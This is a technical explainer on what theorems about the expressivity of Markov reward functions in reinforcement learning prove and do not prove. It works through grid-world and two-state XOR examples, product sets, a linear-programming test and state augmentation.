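# What Markov reward expressivity results do and do not show

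## Reward functions, tasks and what it means to express a task

Reinforcement learning is a branch of machine learning in which a program, the agent, learns by trial and error to collect as much reward as it can. The reward is a number that arrives after each action, and a designer has to use these numbers to express what the agent should do. Markov reward expressivity results are theorems about how much a designer can express when the reward depends only on the present situation and on nothing earlier. The first in the series, *On the Expressivity of Markov Reward* (Abel, Dabney and colleagues, 2021), proved that for some tasks no such reward exists. Two years later, *On The Expressivity of Objective-Specification Formalisms in Reinforcement Learning* (Subramani, Williams and colleagues, 2023) already called this "well-known".

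The theorems do not by themselves show that reward cannot express human goals, that no amount of training will ever produce certain behaviour, or that efforts to align AI systems through reward are bound to fail. Each of these conclusions needs further premises, and identifying them requires some vocabulary.

### A robot on nine squares

A robot starts in the bottom-left corner of a three-by-three grid, with a flag in the top-right corner and a fire in the bottom-right. At each step the robot moves up, down, left or right, and a move into the outer wall leaves it where it was. The episode ends when the robot reaches the flag or the fire.

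The state is the robot's square, and the action is its move. The environment consists of the states, the actions, the transition probabilities (how likely each move is to lead to each square), the start state and a discount factor, introduced below. Abel and colleagues call such an environment, which has no reward, a controlled Markov process. Every move succeeds on a dry floor, but the robot may slide sideways on a slippery one. In the slightly larger textbook grid that Abel and colleagues use for an experiment, it slides with probability 0.35.

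A policy is a rule for choosing actions. In the 2021 theorem, a policy assigns one fixed action to each state, so there are 4⁷ = 16,384 policies when the robot can choose among four actions on each of seven squares. A trajectory is one sequence of states and actions, such as the robot moving up twice and then right twice to reach the flag.

Now let the designer pay 1 for entering the flag square, −1 for entering the fire and 0 for everything else. The return of a trajectory is the discounted sum of its rewards:

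G = r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ + …

The discount factor γ is a number between 0 and 1 that makes later rewards count for less. Murphy (2025) notes in *Reinforcement Learning* that 1 − γ can also be thought of as the chance that the interaction ends at the next step. With γ = 0.9, a four-step trajectory to the flag has a return of 0.9³ = 0.729, and a six-step trajectory has 0.9⁵, about 0.590. The value of a policy is its expected return from the start state. On the dry floor a policy produces a single trajectory, so its value is that trajectory's return. If slips bring a policy to the flag in four steps half the time and in six steps the other half, its value is the average of those two returns, about 0.66.

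### Markov and history-based reward

A Markov reward depends only on the current state, or on the current state, action and next state. A history-based reward may depend on everything that has happened so far.

A Markov reward is enough for the instruction "Reach the flag", because the reward for stepping onto the flag square doesn't need to depend on how the robot got there. But whether a robot has followed the instruction "Reach the flag without having crossed the same square twice" depends on its route. Suppose two robots each reach the flag in six moves. The first goes up, up, right, down, right, up, and never stands on the same square twice. The second goes right, up, up, down, right, up, and passes through the centre square twice. Both end by moving down from the top middle to the centre, then right, then up to the flag. A Markov reward function must give both robots the same reward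 for those three moves, since the squares and the moves are the same. A history-based reward function can withhold the reward for reaching the flag from the second robot.

The wording of an instruction is still a poor guide to the reward it needs. Suppose the floor is dry and the robot always takes the same action in a given square. If it returns to a square, it will repeat what it did before and go round the same loop forever. So every fixed-action policy that reaches the flag never crosses a square twice, and the plain flag reward already separates the policies that obey the longer instruction from those that do not. The two instructions differ in effect only if the floor is slippery, the robot can remember where it has been, or the designer wants to rank trajectories instead of policies.

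Abel and colleagues give three reasons for studying Markov rewards. Such rewards are standard in the field. They match the way economists or biologists use a number for the immediate worth of a situation, such as the cost of buying a solar panel. And the number of possible histories grows so quickly with their length that a reward over histories may be hard to learn from. But history-based rewards exist in practice, and Murphy thinks rewards will generally have to depend on history. His example is an agent trying to shear a sheep for wool in the video game Minecraft. A single moment of play may not show whether the agent has succeeded, and the developers of one such system computed the reward from the last several video frames.

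### The reward hypothesis

The 2021 paper was a response to the reward hypothesis, an older and looser claim. Richard Sutton, one of the founders of reinforcement learning, wrote in 2004 that "all of what we mean by goals and purposes" can be thought of as maximizing the expected sum of a single number received over time. Michael Littman restated the hypothesis in 2017, and Abel, Ho and Harutyunyan (2024), in *Three Dogmas of Reinforcement Learning*, count it among the assumptions that have shaped the whole field.

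*Settling the Reward Hypothesis* (Bowling, Martin and colleagues, 2023) considers Sutton's reward hypothesis alongside John McCarthy's definition of intelligence as the computational part of the ability to achieve goals. Together they imply that solving reinforcement learning would be enough to build AI. Nobody can prove or refute the hypothesis as Sutton worded it, because neither "goals and purposes" nor "well thought of", the phrase that connects them to reward, has a mathematical meaning. A formal test has to begin by choosing a meaning for each, and different choices can lead to different answers.

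### Alice, Bob and the two questions

Abel and colleagues make their choice through a thought experiment. Alice, a designer, has a task in mind and has to turn it into a reward function for Bob, a learning agent who maximizes whatever reward he receives. Abel and colleagues separate the question of what a task is from the question of what signal can convey it to Bob, and they treat reward as an answer only to the second question.

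The task has to be separate from the reward function because otherwise reward would express every task by definition, and there would be nothing to test. Alice's task must therefore exist in some other form first. In a companion post on DeepMind's website, also titled *On the Expressivity of Markov Reward*, Abel, Precup and colleagues (2021) mention that it could be a sentence such as "balance this pole", or an imagined state of affairs such as any winning position in chess. Alice may also know far more about the environment than Bob can perceive.

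Designers often add small rewards along the way so that the agent learns faster. The thought experiment leaves out this use of reward. Abel and colleagues set it aside and ask only whether the reward picks out the right behaviour, not whether Bob would find that behaviour in a reasonable time.

### Three kinds of task

Sentences and imagined states of affairs are too vague for a theorem, so Abel and colleagues restrict Alice to three formats for stating a task. In each, a reward function realizes (or expresses) the task in a given environment if the values or returns it produces satisfy every comparison in the task. V(π) is the value of policy π from the start state, and G(τ) is the return of trajectory τ. Measuring from the start state loses little generality, since we can always add a new start state from which every action leads to the desired distribution of starting positions.

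A set of acceptable policies is a list of good policies, and every policy off the list counts as bad. On the nine squares, Alice might accept exactly those policies that reach the flag. This format has two versions, and they are easy to confuse. In the equal version, all the good policies must tie at the optimum:

V(g) = V(g′) > V(b), for all good policies g and g′ and every bad policy b.

In the range version, the good policies may differ among themselves so long as each beats every bad one:

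V(g) > V(b), for every good policy g and every bad policy b.

On the dry floor, a Markov reward can satisfy the range version of the flag task but not the equal version. Under the simple flag-and-fire reward, policies that reach the flag have values of 0.729 or 0.590, depending on the length of their route, and all others have 0 or less. This satisfies the range version, with every good policy within about 0.14 of the best. Now suppose some Markov reward satisfied the equal version, so that all good policies were optimal. Some good routes include the move from the left-middle square to the centre, and others include the reverse move. Both moves would then be optimal, because under a Markov reward the best move from a square does not depend on how the robot got there. A policy that goes up from the start and then shuttles between those two squares forever would consist entirely of optimal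 moves, so it would tie with the good policies without ever reaching the flag.

Abel and colleagues prove the same point with two states and two actions. There are four policies, and Alice accepts all of them except the one that takes action 2 in both states. Any reward that makes the three good policies tie gives the bad one the same value. If the good policies need not tie, Alice can give action 2 a lower reward than action 1 in both states. Abel and colleagues still treat the equal version as standard because it fits their next task format. Miura (2023), in *On the Expressivity of Multidimensional Markov Reward*, adopted the set of acceptable policies as the definition of a task and derived necessary and sufficient conditions for a suitable reward to exist.

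A policy ordering is a ranking of policies, possibly partial, so that Alice may leave some pairs uncompared. The condition is:

V(π₁) > V(π₂) whenever the task ranks π₁ above π₂, and V(π₁) = V(π₂) whenever it ranks them level.

Alice might rank the policies that reach the flag highest, those that wander safely forever in the middle, and those that walk into the fire lowest. If she could only name the best policy, she could not convey that standing still is better than burning, which is why Abel and colleagues looked beyond optimal policies. Subramani and colleagues also work with orderings, because training often fails to find the optimal policy, and a reward that ranks the imperfect policies correctly is then more likely to give useful guidance. Their orderings are more demanding than Alice's because they rank every pair of policies, including policies that choose actions at random with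 fixed probabilities.

A trajectory ordering ranks individual sequences of states and actions of some fixed length N. The condition has the same form, with returns in place of values:

G(τ₁) > G(τ₂) whenever the task ranks τ₁ above τ₂, and G(τ₁) = G(τ₂) whenever it ranks them level.

This format lets Alice express preferences about how the agent reaches the flag. Among six-step trajectories, she might rank first those that reach the flag without touching a square next to the fire, then those that reach it by a riskier route, and last those that don't reach it. On a slippery floor, one policy can produce all three kinds of trajectory, and a policy ordering compares only the averages over each policy's trajectories.

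### Questions to put to a claim

The 2021 theorem states that each of the three task formats includes tasks that, in some environment, no Markov reward realizes. The definitions can help readers check whether this theorem, or a later result that builds on it, supports the broader conclusions it is cited for.

- Which tasks does the claim cover? "Reward cannot express this" may mean that the good policies cannot all tie, that they cannot all beat the bad ones, or that a reward cannot reproduce an entire ranking. None of these is the same as saying that an agent could not learn one good policy.
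- Which environment? Abel and colleagues fix the states, the transition probabilities and the discount factor before Alice chooses a reward. Subramani and colleagues count the discount factor as part of the objective instead. They also say that one way of specifying objectives can express another only if it can do so in every finite environment, so a single environment is enough for a verdict of "cannot".
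- What may the reward depend on? Skalse and Abate, in *The Reward Hypothesis is False*, show that no scalar Markov reward expresses certain tasks and conclude that the hypothesis is false. Sutton's sentence contains the word "scalar" but not the word "Markov", so the argument needs a further premise. It might come from the word "received", if that means that the agent can compute the reward from its latest observation. Bowling and colleagues point out that the word could equally refer to a signal from an outside observer.
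- Who produces the reward? Alice writes hers by hand for an environment that she knows. Many developers instead fit a reward model, a function trained on human or machine judgements, and use its output as the reward. According to Subramani and colleagues, many earlier reward models give a number for one transition at a time, which builds in the Markov restriction whether or not the developers meant to impose it.
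- Does the system at issue meet the conditions? The theorem concerns finite environments, policies with one fixed action per state, and rewards that are Markov and free of randomness. Abel and colleagues themselves call relaxing their assumptions "a critical direction for future work". A person who applies the theorem to a particular AI system has to say what that system's states are, and has to show that they leave out the part of the past on which the task depends.

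## What the 2021 impossibility theorem proves

In Theorem 4.1, their main negative result, Abel and colleagues prove that for each of the three task formats, there is an environment and a task that no Markov reward function realizes in that environment. The proof needs only one example for each format, and a two-state environment provides all three.

Abel and colleagues make six assumptions:

- The reward function is Markov and deterministic, so the same state, action and next state always bring the same reward.
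- The policies are deterministic, with one fixed action for each state.
- The environment is finite, and the current state and action determine the probabilities of the next state.
- The discount factor belongs to the environment, so Alice cannot choose it.
- Only the task matters, and not the way in which reward shapes Bob's learning.
- The value from the start state (or the return, for trajectories) is the right test of whether a reward realizes a task.

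### Each action exactly once

An agent starts in the left of two states and has two actions, 1 and 2. Either action moves it to the other state. Alice wants the agent to take a different action in each state. If we write a policy as its action on the left followed by its action on the right, she accepts 12 and 21 and rejects 11 and 22. Abel and colleagues compare this task to the logical function XOR ("exclusive or"), which is true when exactly one of its two inputs is true.

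A Markov reward function in this environment amounts to four numbers: a₁ and a₂ for actions 1 and 2 on the left, and b₁ and b₂ for actions 1 and 2 on the right. Over two steps, the agent can follow four trajectories:

| Actions | Alice's verdict | Return |
|---|---|---|
| 1, then 2 | good | a₁ + γb₂ |
| 2, then 1 | good | a₂ + γb₁ |
| 1, then 1 | bad | a₁ + γb₁ |
| 2, then 2 | bad | a₂ + γb₂ |

The two good returns add up to a₁ + a₂ + γb₁ + γb₂. The two bad returns have the same sum, because they contain the same four terms in different pairings. So no Markov reward can give both good trajectories higher returns than both bad ones, because the good returns would then have the larger sum.

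This completes the proof for trajectory orderings. Each policy repeats its two steps forever, so its value is its two-step return divided by 1 − γ². The same sums therefore rule out a reward for the set {12, 21}, whether Alice wants the good policies to tie or only to beat the bad ones. A set of tied good policies is also a policy ordering with two levels, so the example covers policy orderings too.

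Alice would need the reward for action 2 on the right to depend on what the agent did on the left. A Markov reward cannot depend on that unless the state records it. Bowling and colleagues call this type of failure "entailment", because making some policies good forces others to be good too.

Abel and colleagues prove that Alice would still fail if she could choose the transition probabilities, or the discount factor, along with the reward. This follows from the policy improvement theorem, a standard result in reinforcement learning. If a policy is not optimal from every state, then some change to its action in a single state produces a policy that does at least as well from every state. Suppose that 12 and 21 both beat 11 and 22. Any single change to 12 gives 11 or 22, which are worse from the start state, so 12 must be optimal from every state. The same holds for 21. But then both actions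 are optimal in both states, so 11 and 22 are also optimal, which contradicts the assumption.

The argument also applies to larger environments. Abel and colleagues give the example of a robot on a grid that should always move in the same direction. On the nine squares of the previous section, Alice would accept four of the 16,384 policies (all up, all down, all left, all right). Any two of these differ in every square, so changing the action in one square of an accepted policy always produces one she would reject, and no Markov reward can rank these four policies above all the others.

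### A state that the agent never reaches

A second example in the 2021 paper fails for a different reason. It again has two states and two actions, but now an agent that takes action 2 on the left stays on the left. Alice accepts only the policy 21. The policies 21 and 22 differ only in what the agent would do on the right, and under both of them it never goes there. They produce the same trajectory, so Alice cannot choose a reward that gives one a higher value than the other.

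Bowling and colleagues call this the "steady state" type. In their framework, preferences between policies must be based on the outcomes the policies produce, and a preference for 21 over 22 is not. Abel and colleagues note that Silviu Pitis's earlier axioms for reinforcement learning excluded such preferences, and they treat XOR as the more interesting case.

The distinction matters because the failure involving the unreachable state doesn't come from the Markov restriction. Two policies that produce the same history get the same return under a history-based reward too. In an appendix, Abel and colleagues seem to accept the suggestion that all their failures come from restricting rewards to be Markov, but this one does not. Having the agent sometimes start on the right fixes this failure, because 21 and 22 then behave differently and a Markov reward can single out 21. Anyone who cites Theorem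 4.1 as evidence about Markov rewards in particular should rely on the XOR example.

### The sets that a reward can make optimal

Skalse and Abate (*On the Limitations of Markovian Rewards*, 2024) point out that the 2021 paper gives a counterexample for each format but no necessary and sufficient conditions. Abel and colleagues left a precise description of all inexpressible tasks to future work. For the format that specifies a set of acceptable policies, which must all be optimal, a description follows from the standard theory of optimal policies. The counts below are derived from that theory and do not appear in the 2021 paper.

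Assume that every policy reaches every state, which removes the problem of unreachable states. Let V\*(s) be the best value that any policy can achieve from state s, and let Q\*(s, a) be the value of taking action a in s and acting optimally from then on. The difference

L(s, a) = V\*(s) − Q\*(s, a)

is the loss from taking action a in state s. It is zero for the best actions in that state and positive for all others. The shortfall of a policy π, compared with the best possible value from the start state s₀, is the sum of its losses over all states:

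V\*(s₀) − V(π) = Σₛ dπ(s) · L(s, π(s))

Here dπ(s) is the expected number of visits to s, with later visits discounted. Every dπ(s) is positive because every policy reaches every state. A policy is therefore optimal exactly when its loss is zero in every state, which means that it always takes one of the best actions available in the state it is in.

So the optimal policies always form what we can call a product set. Each state has a list of best actions, and the set contains every policy that picks one action from each list. The converse also holds. Given any lists, Alice can give a reward of 0 for each action on its state's list and −1 for any other, and then exactly the policies that keep to the lists are optimal. Skalse and Abate use this reward to prove a version of the result that also covers policies that choose actions at random.

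XOR is not a product set. A product set that includes both 12 and 21 must allow both actions in each state, so it also includes 11 and 22.

With two states and two actions, each state can allow action 1, action 2, or both. The four policies form 15 non-empty sets, of which 3 × 3 = 9 are product sets. The other six fail: {12, 21}, {11, 22}, and the four sets that leave out exactly one policy. If Alice only needs the good policies to score higher than the bad ones, only {12, 21} and {11, 22} still fail. The other four become possible because she can give lower reward to the actions of the rejected policy.

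The proportion falls quickly in larger environments. With four states and three actions, each state has seven possible lists, so there are 7⁴ = 2,401 product sets. The 81 policies form about 2.4 × 10²⁴ non-empty sets. The number of acceptable policies makes a large difference:

| Policies in the set | Possible sets | Sets that a Markov reward can make exactly optimal | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 81 | 81 | 100% |
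| 2 | 3,240 | 324 | 10% |
| 3 | 85,320 | 108 | 0.13% |
| 4 | 1,663,740 | 486 | 0.03% |
| 5 | 25,621,596 | 0 | 0% |

Two policies form a product set only if they differ in exactly one state. Eight of a policy's 80 possible partners meet this condition, which gives the 10%. No set of five policies works, because the size of a product set is the product of the lengths of its lists, and five is not a product of ones, twos and threes. Relaxing the requirement from a tie to a range does not help with pairs, because the single-change argument that ruled out XOR also rules out any pair that differs in more than one state.

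### Computing a reward or ruling one out

Abel and colleagues also prove that, for any finite environment and any task in one of the three formats, a polynomial-time algorithm can find a Markov reward that realizes the task or establish that none exists.

The algorithm works because value is a linear function of the rewards. Let ρπ(s, a) be the expected discounted number of times that policy π takes action a in state s. Alice can compute these numbers from the transition probabilities before she has chosen any rewards. Then

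V(π) = Σₛ,ₐ ρπ(s, a) · R(s, a)

and only the rewards R(s, a) are unknown. "Policy g must beat policy b" becomes the inequality V(g) ≥ V(b) + ε, where ε is a margin. A linear program is a standard method for maximizing one quantity subject to inequalities of this kind, and Alice uses it to make ε as large as possible. If ε can be positive, the program returns suitable rewards. Otherwise no Markov reward realizes the task. In the XOR example, one inequality requires 12 to beat 11 and another requires 21 to beat 22. Added together, they reduce to 0 ≥ 2ε, so no positive margin exists.

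For a set of acceptable policies, the program does not need to compare every good policy with every bad one. It only compares the good policies with what Abel and colleagues call the fringe: bad policies that differ from some good policy in exactly one state. This is enough because, by the policy improvement theorem, any bad policy can climb to an optimal one through single changes, none of which makes it worse. The optimal policy has to be in the good set, since otherwise some climb from a good policy would pass through the fringe, where every policy is worse than the good ones. A climb that starts at a bad policy therefore also crosses the fringe before it enters the good set, so the bad policy can be no better than the fringe policy that it passes through. With four states, three actions and one good policy, the fringe has eight members, while there are 80 bad policies. (Abel and colleagues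 bound the fringe by the number of actions times the number of good policies. That leaves out the number of states, but the correct bound is still polynomial.)

The method's running time is polynomial in the length of Alice's specification, which can be enormous. A complete policy ordering on the nine squares ranks 16,384 policies. Abel and colleagues suggest that a trajectory ordering could express an instruction such as reaching a goal safely in fewer than thirty steps, but with four possible moves there are about 10¹⁸ sequences of thirty moves. The method also requires Alice to know the transition probabilities, which designers of learning agents often don't know, and it assumes she can use any real number as a reward. Abel and colleagues show that, for policy orderings, the problem becomes NP-hard if she may use only a limited set of values, such as 0 and 1, so no known algorithm solves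 every instance in polynomial time.

If Alice is unsure which of several environments Bob will face, she can combine the inequalities from all of them in one program. Solving it gives a single reward that works in every environment, if one exists. There may be none even when each environment has a suitable reward of its own. Suppose an agent moves between two places, A and B, and Alice wants it to take action 1 in A and action 2 in B. In the first environment, action 1 keeps the agent where it is and action 2 moves it to the other place. The agent should stay in A and leave B, so A needs the higher reward. In the second environment the actions have the opposite effects, so the agent should leave A and stay in B, and B needs the higher reward. Abel and colleagues prove the result only for rewards that depend on the state alone, though they suspect that similar cases exist for other Markov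 rewards. A reward that can also depend on the action solves their example, because Alice can directly reward action 1 in A and action 2 in B.

Abel and colleagues also tested whether an agent can learn from a reward that the program has designed. They used a slippery textbook grid with a flag and a fire, and accepted only two policies, both extremely cautious. Next to the fire, these policies choose a move at right angles to the direction of progress and rely on slips to carry the agent forward. The agent used Q-learning, a standard algorithm that estimates the value of each action in each state by trial and error. Over 50 runs of 250 episodes each, it quickly found one of the two accepted policies when trained on the designed reward, and settled on slightly different behaviour when trained on the usual flag-and-fire reward. Abel and colleagues do not call either result better, since the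 two rewards convey different objectives. They expected the agent to learn quickly from the designed reward because the two policies already contain so much knowledge about the right behaviour.

A finding that no reward exists can also be useful. In a later summary of the work, *On the Expressivity of Markov Reward (Extended Abstract)*, Abel, Dabney and colleagues (2022) suggest using the algorithms to detect when the states do not contain enough information for the desired task.

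### Random sets and the tasks people want

Abel and colleagues used their algorithm to estimate how often no Markov reward can realize a set of acceptable policies. For each data point they sampled 200 random sets and tested them under two criteria, one requiring the good policies to tie and the other requiring only that they beat the bad ones. By default, the environment had four states, three actions, a discount factor of 0.95 and randomly chosen transition probabilities. They varied the number of states and actions, the discount factor, the randomness of the transitions, the number of good policies and how much the good policies differed from one another.

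In nearly all cases, some of the sampled sets could not be expressed by any Markov reward. In many cases, a reward could rank the good policies above the bad ones but could not make the good policies tie with each other. Sets were less likely to be expressible when they contained more policies, and when those policies differed in more states. Abel and colleagues conclude that inexpressible tasks "are not only found in manufactured corner cases", although they warn that the trends may be specific to the environments they chose.

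The product-set argument predicts both trends in the acceptable sets. A set is less likely to contain every combination of its members' actions if it is larger or if its members differ in many states. The exact proportions depend heavily on how the sets were drawn, which the paper's appendix leaves ambiguous. It gives two as the default number of good policies, but it also describes drawing the number at random between one and the total number of policies. With 81 policies in total, the second procedure would produce almost no sets that a reward could make exactly optimal.

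The count and the experiment don't measure how often tasks that people want would fail. A random set of forty policies has no purpose behind it, whereas the tasks people want usually have a short description that often translates directly into a reward. For example, suppose the task on the nine squares is "Never enter the fire", and Alice gives a reward of −1 for entering the fire and 0 for everything else. Every policy that never enters the fire has a value of exactly 0, and every other policy has a negative value. This reward realizes the task in the strict version, with all the good policies tied, even though a random set of the same size would almost certainly fail.

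A task with a short description may still be impossible to express with a Markov reward. For example, no Markov reward realizes "always move in the same direction" on the grid. We therefore can't use the share of random sets that fail to determine whether a particular task can be expressed, and have to examine the task itself. Skalse and Abate take a more informative approach by examining whole classes of tasks with a recognizable purpose, such as balancing several objectives or avoiding risk. A later section covers their work.

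### Whether some behaviour is beyond the reach of reward

For every fixed-action policy that Theorem 4.1 covers, some reward can bring that policy about, so the theorem does not show that any of these behaviours is impossible to produce with a reward. *Utility Theory for Sequential Decision Making* (Shakerinava and Ravanbakhsh, 2022) gives a simple reward that works for any such policy. The agent receives +1 whenever it takes the action that the policy prescribes and −1 whenever it takes any other. In an environment that runs forever, the chosen policy earns the maximum reward at every step, so it is optimal.

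The recipe needs a small change when episodes can end. Suppose that on the nine squares, with γ = 0.9, Alice picks a policy that takes the robot up, right, up and right to the flag. The policy also prescribes a move left in the bottom-middle square, which the robot does not visit on this route. The robot gets +1 four times, for a return of about 3.44, and the episode ends. If the robot instead goes down from the centre but otherwise follows the policy, it circles the four squares in the bottom-left corner forever. Each lap has three correct actions and one wrong one, and the return is about 5.29, so the robot does better by circling than by reaching the flag. If Alice instead gives 0 for correct actions and −1 for wrong ones, as in the reward that Skalse and Abate use, the chosen policy has a return of 0 and no policy can have a higher one.

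A policy that differs from the chosen one only in squares the robot never visits will still tie with it, but the two produce the same behaviour. In the XOR case too, Alice can make either 12 or 21 the only optimal policy, but she cannot make both optimal while keeping 11 and 22 below them. If she would be content with an agent that uses each action once, she can choose one of these two policies and reward it.

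The single-policy result does not cover behaviour that depends on something the state does not record, or behaviour that has to be random. Skalse and Abate give the example of playing rock, paper and scissors with equal probability. If this policy is optimal under a Markov reward, then always playing rock is also optimal, so no Markov reward can make the random policy the only optimal one.

Skalse and Abate say the question of expressivity becomes "rather trivial" if a task is just one desired policy. Like Subramani and colleagues, they study rankings of policies instead because training usually cannot find the optimal policy in a complex environment such as robotics.

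The repaired reward on the nine squares identifies the best policy correctly, but it ranks walking into the fire well above standing still. A robot that ignores the chosen policy and goes right twice from the start takes two wrong actions before the fire ends the episode, for a return of −1 − 0.9 = −1.9. A robot that stays at the start and pushes against the left wall forever takes a wrong action at every step, for a return of −10. The plain flag-and-fire reward gives these two robots −0.9 and 0, so if training stops short of the optimum, Alice may be worse off with the repaired reward.

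Bowling and colleagues raise a different objection. If a goal is defined as a certain behaviour, they argue, an agent with that goal has little left to work out. It only has to carry out the policy that defines the goal, or express the same policy in another form, which fits badly with McCarthy's view that intelligence lies in the computation. The objection applies fully to rewarding each action. To write such a reward, Alice must already know the right action in every state, in which case she could program the agent directly. The single-policy result therefore refutes the claim that some fixed-action behaviour cannot be expressed by any reward, but it does not help a designer who knows what outcome she wants and not how to achieve it. Bowling and colleagues therefore prefer to define goals as preferences over what happens, without reference to the environment, and to leave the agent to discover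 which behaviour brings about the preferred outcomes.

### From "there exist" to "for any"

Restating the theorem can also change its meaning. In *The syntax and semantics of goals* (2026), Abel and Ho, who both worked on the 2021 paper, give a version they label informal. They write that "for any finite Markov controlled process" there exists a set of acceptable policies that no Markov reward function expresses. Theorem 4.1 asserts only that such a set exists in some environment. That one exists in every finite environment does not follow from a single counterexample.

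Almost every environment of interest has a set of acceptable policies that no Markov reward can realize. Abel and colleagues remark in their appendix that examples like XOR "likely exist" whenever there is more than one state and more than one action, and the argument from single changes proves it. Take any environment with at least two states that each offer at least two actions. Choose two policies that differ in exactly two states, and let Alice accept only those two. Suppose some Markov reward ranks both above all other policies. Changing either policy's action in any one state produces a rejected policy, which is worse from the start state. By the policy improvement theorem, both accepted policies must then be optimal from every state. A policy that copies one of them in the first of the two states and the other in the second is therefore optimal too, which contradicts the ranking because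 Alice rejects that policy. So no Markov reward realizes the set, whatever the transition probabilities and discount factor, even if Alice does not require the two accepted policies to tie.

With only one state, the claim is false. Each policy is one action repeated forever, so Alice can realize any set of policies she likes by assigning a reward of 1 to each action she accepts and 0 to the rest, which leaves all the good policies tied. Because a single-state environment is finite, the restatement needs the extra condition about states and actions.

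The exception does little harm, since few people would apply the theorem to an environment with one state. Readers can easily make a larger error by taking "in every environment, there is some task that no Markov reward expresses" to mean "in every environment, no Markov reward expresses the task", where the task is whichever one they have in mind. The proof supports only the first claim. Its inexpressible set consists of two policies chosen only because they differ in two states, and a Markov reward can express "never enter the fire" in the same environment.

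## How the result depends on a fixed state space

Whether a reward is Markov depends on what the designer includes in the state. On the nine squares, a Markov reward can express "Reach the flag" when the state is the robot's square. If the state were only the robot's column, stepping right onto the flag would have to earn the same reward as stepping right into the fire, so no Markov reward could express the instruction.

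*Neural Reward Machines* (2024) gives an example in which the state leaves out part of the past. An agent has to visit items on a grid, and the state is the current image. The image shows which item the agent is standing on but not which items it has already visited, so a reward for completing the set can't be a function of the image. Adding the missing information to the state, which is called state augmentation, makes the same reward Markov. State augmentation can also fix both main examples from the 2021 paper.

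### Always move in the same direction

Abel and colleagues define the state as a pair of coordinates when they say that no Markov reward can make a robot always move in the same direction. On a 10 by 10 grid, that gives 100 states. If Alice adds the robot's first chosen direction to the state, there are at most 401. One is the start square before the first move, with no direction recorded, and the others are the up to 400 combinations of square and direction possible afterwards.

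Alice gives a reward of 0 for the first move and for each later move in the recorded direction, and −1 for any other move. This reward depends only on the new state and the action, so it is Markov. A robot that keeps moving in its first direction has a return of 0, and a policy with any chance of leaving that direction has a negative value. The optimal policies are therefore exactly those that choose a direction and keep to it.

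Alice needs the record if the floor is slippery, because the robot may slide to squares that do not show which direction it first took. She does not need it on a dry floor with a fixed start. A robot that has kept to one direction is either still on the start square or in a straight line from it, so its square shows which way it went. Alice can give a reward of 0 for any move on the start square, 0 for moves that lead directly away from it and −1 for everything else. The formal task with four accepted policies is still inexpressible on the dry floor, but only because it excludes some policies for what they would do on squares they never reach.

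In their post on DeepMind's website, Abel and colleagues describe a task in which the state must record something about the robot's past even when the floor is dry. The robot should go all the way around a central obstacle, either clockwise or counterclockwise. Both routes pass through every square of the ring, so you can't tell from the robot's current square which way it set out. On a ring of eight squares, recording the first direction raises the number of states from 8 to at most 17.

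### Each action exactly once

In the XOR example, the agent alternates between a left and a right state, and Alice wants it to take a different action in each. She can split the right state in two according to the action the agent has just taken on the left. The left state doesn't record earlier actions, so there are three states: left, right after action 1, and right after action 2. Alice gives a reward of 1 when the agent's action on the right differs from the recorded one, and 0 otherwise.

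With two actions in each of three states, there are eight policies:

| On the left | On the right after 1 | On the right after 2 | Actions the agent takes | Reward per round |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2 | 1 | 1, then 2 | 1 |
| 1 | 2 | 2 | 1, then 2 | 1 |
| 2 | 1 | 1 | 2, then 1 | 1 |
| 2 | 2 | 1 | 2, then 1 | 1 |
| 1 | 1 | 1 | 1, then 1 | 0 |
| 1 | 1 | 2 | 1, then 1 | 0 |
| 2 | 1 | 2 | 2, then 2 | 0 |
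| 2 | 2 | 2 | 2, then 2 | 0 |

Four policies are optimal, and each produces a trajectory that Alice wants. The impossibility proof relied on the reward for action 2 on the right appearing in both a good return and a bad one. That action can now have one reward after action 1 and another after action 2, so the sums no longer have to match.

The optimal policies come in pairs that differ only in a state they never reach, so Alice still can't accept one policy in a pair and reject the other. Augmenting the state space removes the failure caused by the Markov restriction but not the one caused by unreachable states.

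### What the repair changes

Augmenting the state space changes the set of policies, and so changes the formal task. The original XOR task is the set {12, 21}, out of four policies on two states. The repaired task is a set of four policies out of eight on three states. Two of those four use the record to choose their action on the right, which no policy on the original states could do. On the 10 by 10 grid, the number of policies rises from 4¹⁰⁰, about 10⁶⁰, to as many as 4⁴⁰¹, about 10²⁴¹.

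Alice could instead keep Bob's states the same and let only the reward depend on the record, which makes it a history-based reward. Bob still has four policies. The two that Alice accepts, 12 and 21, get a reward of 1 in each round, while 11 and 22 get 0, so this reward realizes the original task. But action 2 on the right now sometimes gives Bob a reward of 1 and sometimes 0, and his state doesn't include the record that determines which he gets.

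Abel and colleagues discuss history-based rewards in an appendix of anticipated questions. They take the environment as fixed, and Alice receives it with its states and actions already determined. They say that allowing history-based rewards would raise new questions, such as whether the state space must also change "so as to retain the Markov property". They find it natural to ask about Markov rewards for a given environment, but acknowledge that going beyond them is important.

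Fixing the state space is a reasonable way to limit the scope of a theorem, but what the state includes matters in practice. In *Expressive Reward Synthesis with the Runtime Monitoring Language*, Donnelly, Ferrando and Belardinelli (2025) tested what happens when the reward depends on a record of past events that the agent does not have. Their agent had to reach the letters A, B, C and D on a grid in that order, and touching a letter out of turn failed the attempt. Whether moving onto C was correct therefore depended on which letters the agent had already reached. Over 1,000 episodes, agents whose state included the record learned to succeed consistently, while an agent without it did not learn the task reliably. Agents with the record also succeeded without intermediate rewards for progress, so those rewards do not explain the difference.

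Theorem 4.1 shows that a Markov reward cannot convey an instruction such as "always move in the same direction" if the states leave out the robot's first direction. Augmentation does not refute this result, which concerns the original states, but the result does not rule out conveying the instruction with a reward over augmented states. Anyone who uses the theorem to argue that some goal is inexpressible therefore has to explain why the designer couldn't use a richer state description.

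Abel and colleagues prove in Proposition 4.2 that changing the transition probabilities or the discount factor does not make the XOR example expressible with a Markov reward. For example, if Alice sets the discount factor to 0, the action on the right no longer counts, so 11 ties with 12. They also tie if she changes the transitions so that the agent never leaves the left. She needs separate states for being on the right after action 1 and being on the right after action 2, and neither change adds them.

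### How much history to store

Researchers were using state augmentation long before 2021. In *Rewarding Behaviors*, Bacchus, Boutilier and Grove consider an agent that should earn a reward for delivering coffee only if someone asked for it within the last k steps. The designer can add a variable to the state that records either the number of steps since the latest request, up to k, or that no request is open. If k is 10, this variable has eleven possible values.

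An expanded state in their scheme is an original state with a label that summarizes the relevant history. The expansion has to satisfy three conditions:

- Each original state has a version with an empty history, for use at the start.
- Each possible transition between original states has exactly one counterpart from each expanded version of the first state, with the same probability.
- The reward attached to an expanded state equals the reward that the original, history-based function gives for the history leading to it.

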